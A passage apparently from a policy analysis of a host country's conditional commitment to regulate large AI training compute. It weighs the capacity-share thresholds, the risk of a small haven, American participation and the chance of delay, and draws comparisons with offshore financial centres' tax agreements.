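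With a threshold of 75 per cent, the United States and the EU could meet the condition together, without China. This is reasonable if the host mainly fears losing foreign developers, few of whom are likely to move their most valuable work to China. But if the American share reached 78 per cent, the United States could meet the condition alone, and the host would have no protection against competition from its Gulf neighbours. The host could prevent this by also requiring equivalent duties from at least two competitors.

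### With the United States in

At the end of 2026 the panel would have to reject the condition, as these likely findings show:

| Competitor | Assumed share | Equivalent duties in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | No. The federal measures are voluntary or informal, and California has no licensing system. |
| China | 10% | Unclear. |
| EU | 5% | Probably, though the panel would have to compare the AI Act's details. |
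| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia | 5% | No clear evidence of them. |

Suppose Congress then passes a law like the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the law takes effect in January 2028. If the panel accepts both that law and the AI Act, the competitors with equivalent duties have 77 per cent of world capacity, and the host's deferred duties begin that spring.

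Developers would then gain little by leaving the host for America or Europe, but they could still go to the UAE. Its assumed 2 per cent of world capacity is about 340,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in nine days if one developer could use them all. Developers could therefore train a model above the threshold even in a small holdout.

A small haven probably could not train the most advanced models. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training runs might take 2 × 10^29 operations and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Whether such a haven is dangerous depends partly on whether the worst risks come from models of a fixed size, which become cheaper to train every year, or only from the largest models.

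American participation would also make it easier to press the UAE. The United States would have its own rules for a haven to undercut, as Belfield assumed in 2024, and a threat to withhold chips would no longer look like an attempt to win business for American data centres. The G20's 2009 threat to small financial centres may have gained credibility in the same way.

### With the United States out

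The condition cannot be met unless Congress legislates. Even if every other named competitor adopted equivalent duties, together they would have only 20 per cent of world capacity. A presidential promise to seek legislation would not count either, since Congress did not pass the legislation after a similar promise to FATCA's partners.

The duties that applied from signature would continue, so foreign governments would know where the host's large data centres were, operators would know their customers, and models would be harder to steal. The Bahamian letter produced nothing comparable while the Bahamas waited for Switzerland.

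In January 2029 the host would have to choose whether to evaluate models without American participation or withdraw. Its choice would depend on whether it expected to lose its chips. The United States could threaten that loss without adopting the duties itself, much as it joined the G20's threat against Panama in 2016. But American developers might prefer the host to remain permissive, and Washington might agree. Without American support, the other exporters would struggle to carry out the threat against a buyer of American chips.

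If the host stayed in the agreement and began the evaluations, the effect on safety might be small, because a developer whose model was likely to fail could train it in the United States instead. The host would lose the customer without preventing the model's release. The Bahamas made this relocation argument in 2002, and it is stronger for AI because a single released model could do harm everywhere.

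The host could make the condition less dependent on the United States by adding a separate trigger for capacity elsewhere. About 28 per cent of world capacity is outside the United States. The EU, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia together have 10 per cent of world capacity in this example, or just over a third of the non-US share. If equivalent duties in all four were enough to meet the trigger, the host would have some protection from its closest rivals, and none of the four could offer lax rules to attract business from the others. The host would still lose developers to the United States, so it might accept this trigger only for less demanding duties, such as evaluating a model without the power to block its release.

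### Does such a condition invite delay?

The strongest reason to reject the host's offer is that AI is developing too quickly for a two-year wait. At the recent rate of growth, the world will have about 11 times as much computing capacity in January 2029 as in January 2027. The host may have built several more data centres by then, and its operators will have more money to resist regulation. A tax authority can often still collect the tax when bank records arrive two years late, but a government cannot recall a dangerous model once copies have spread.

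The condition might also encourage several hosts to wait for each other to legislate. Each could justify its delay by citing another host that has no law, and the United States could cite all of them. Petrie and colleagues observe that major states are already reluctant to regulate AI without credible assurances that their competitors will do the same.

The host could reply that its draft has limits that the offshore centres' letters lacked. Some duties apply at once, a panel decides whether the condition has been met, and the wait ends on a fixed date. A government that only wanted to delay would probably object to that date. Unconditional promises are not necessarily faster either. Samoa's apparently unconditional promise of 2002 had produced no agreements seven years later.

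This reply is persuasive for registration, customer checks and security, which the host would begin immediately, but less so for the power to block a model. The final date works only if the host believes the exporters will withhold chips. If the exporters can make that threat credible, they could probably obtain the evaluations now without offering a two-year wait. If they cannot agree on an embargo, they have good reason to accept the condition, because some safeguards would start at once in a country that might otherwise refuse them all. But the final date would then depend on a threat in 2029 that the exporters had been unable to make in 2027.
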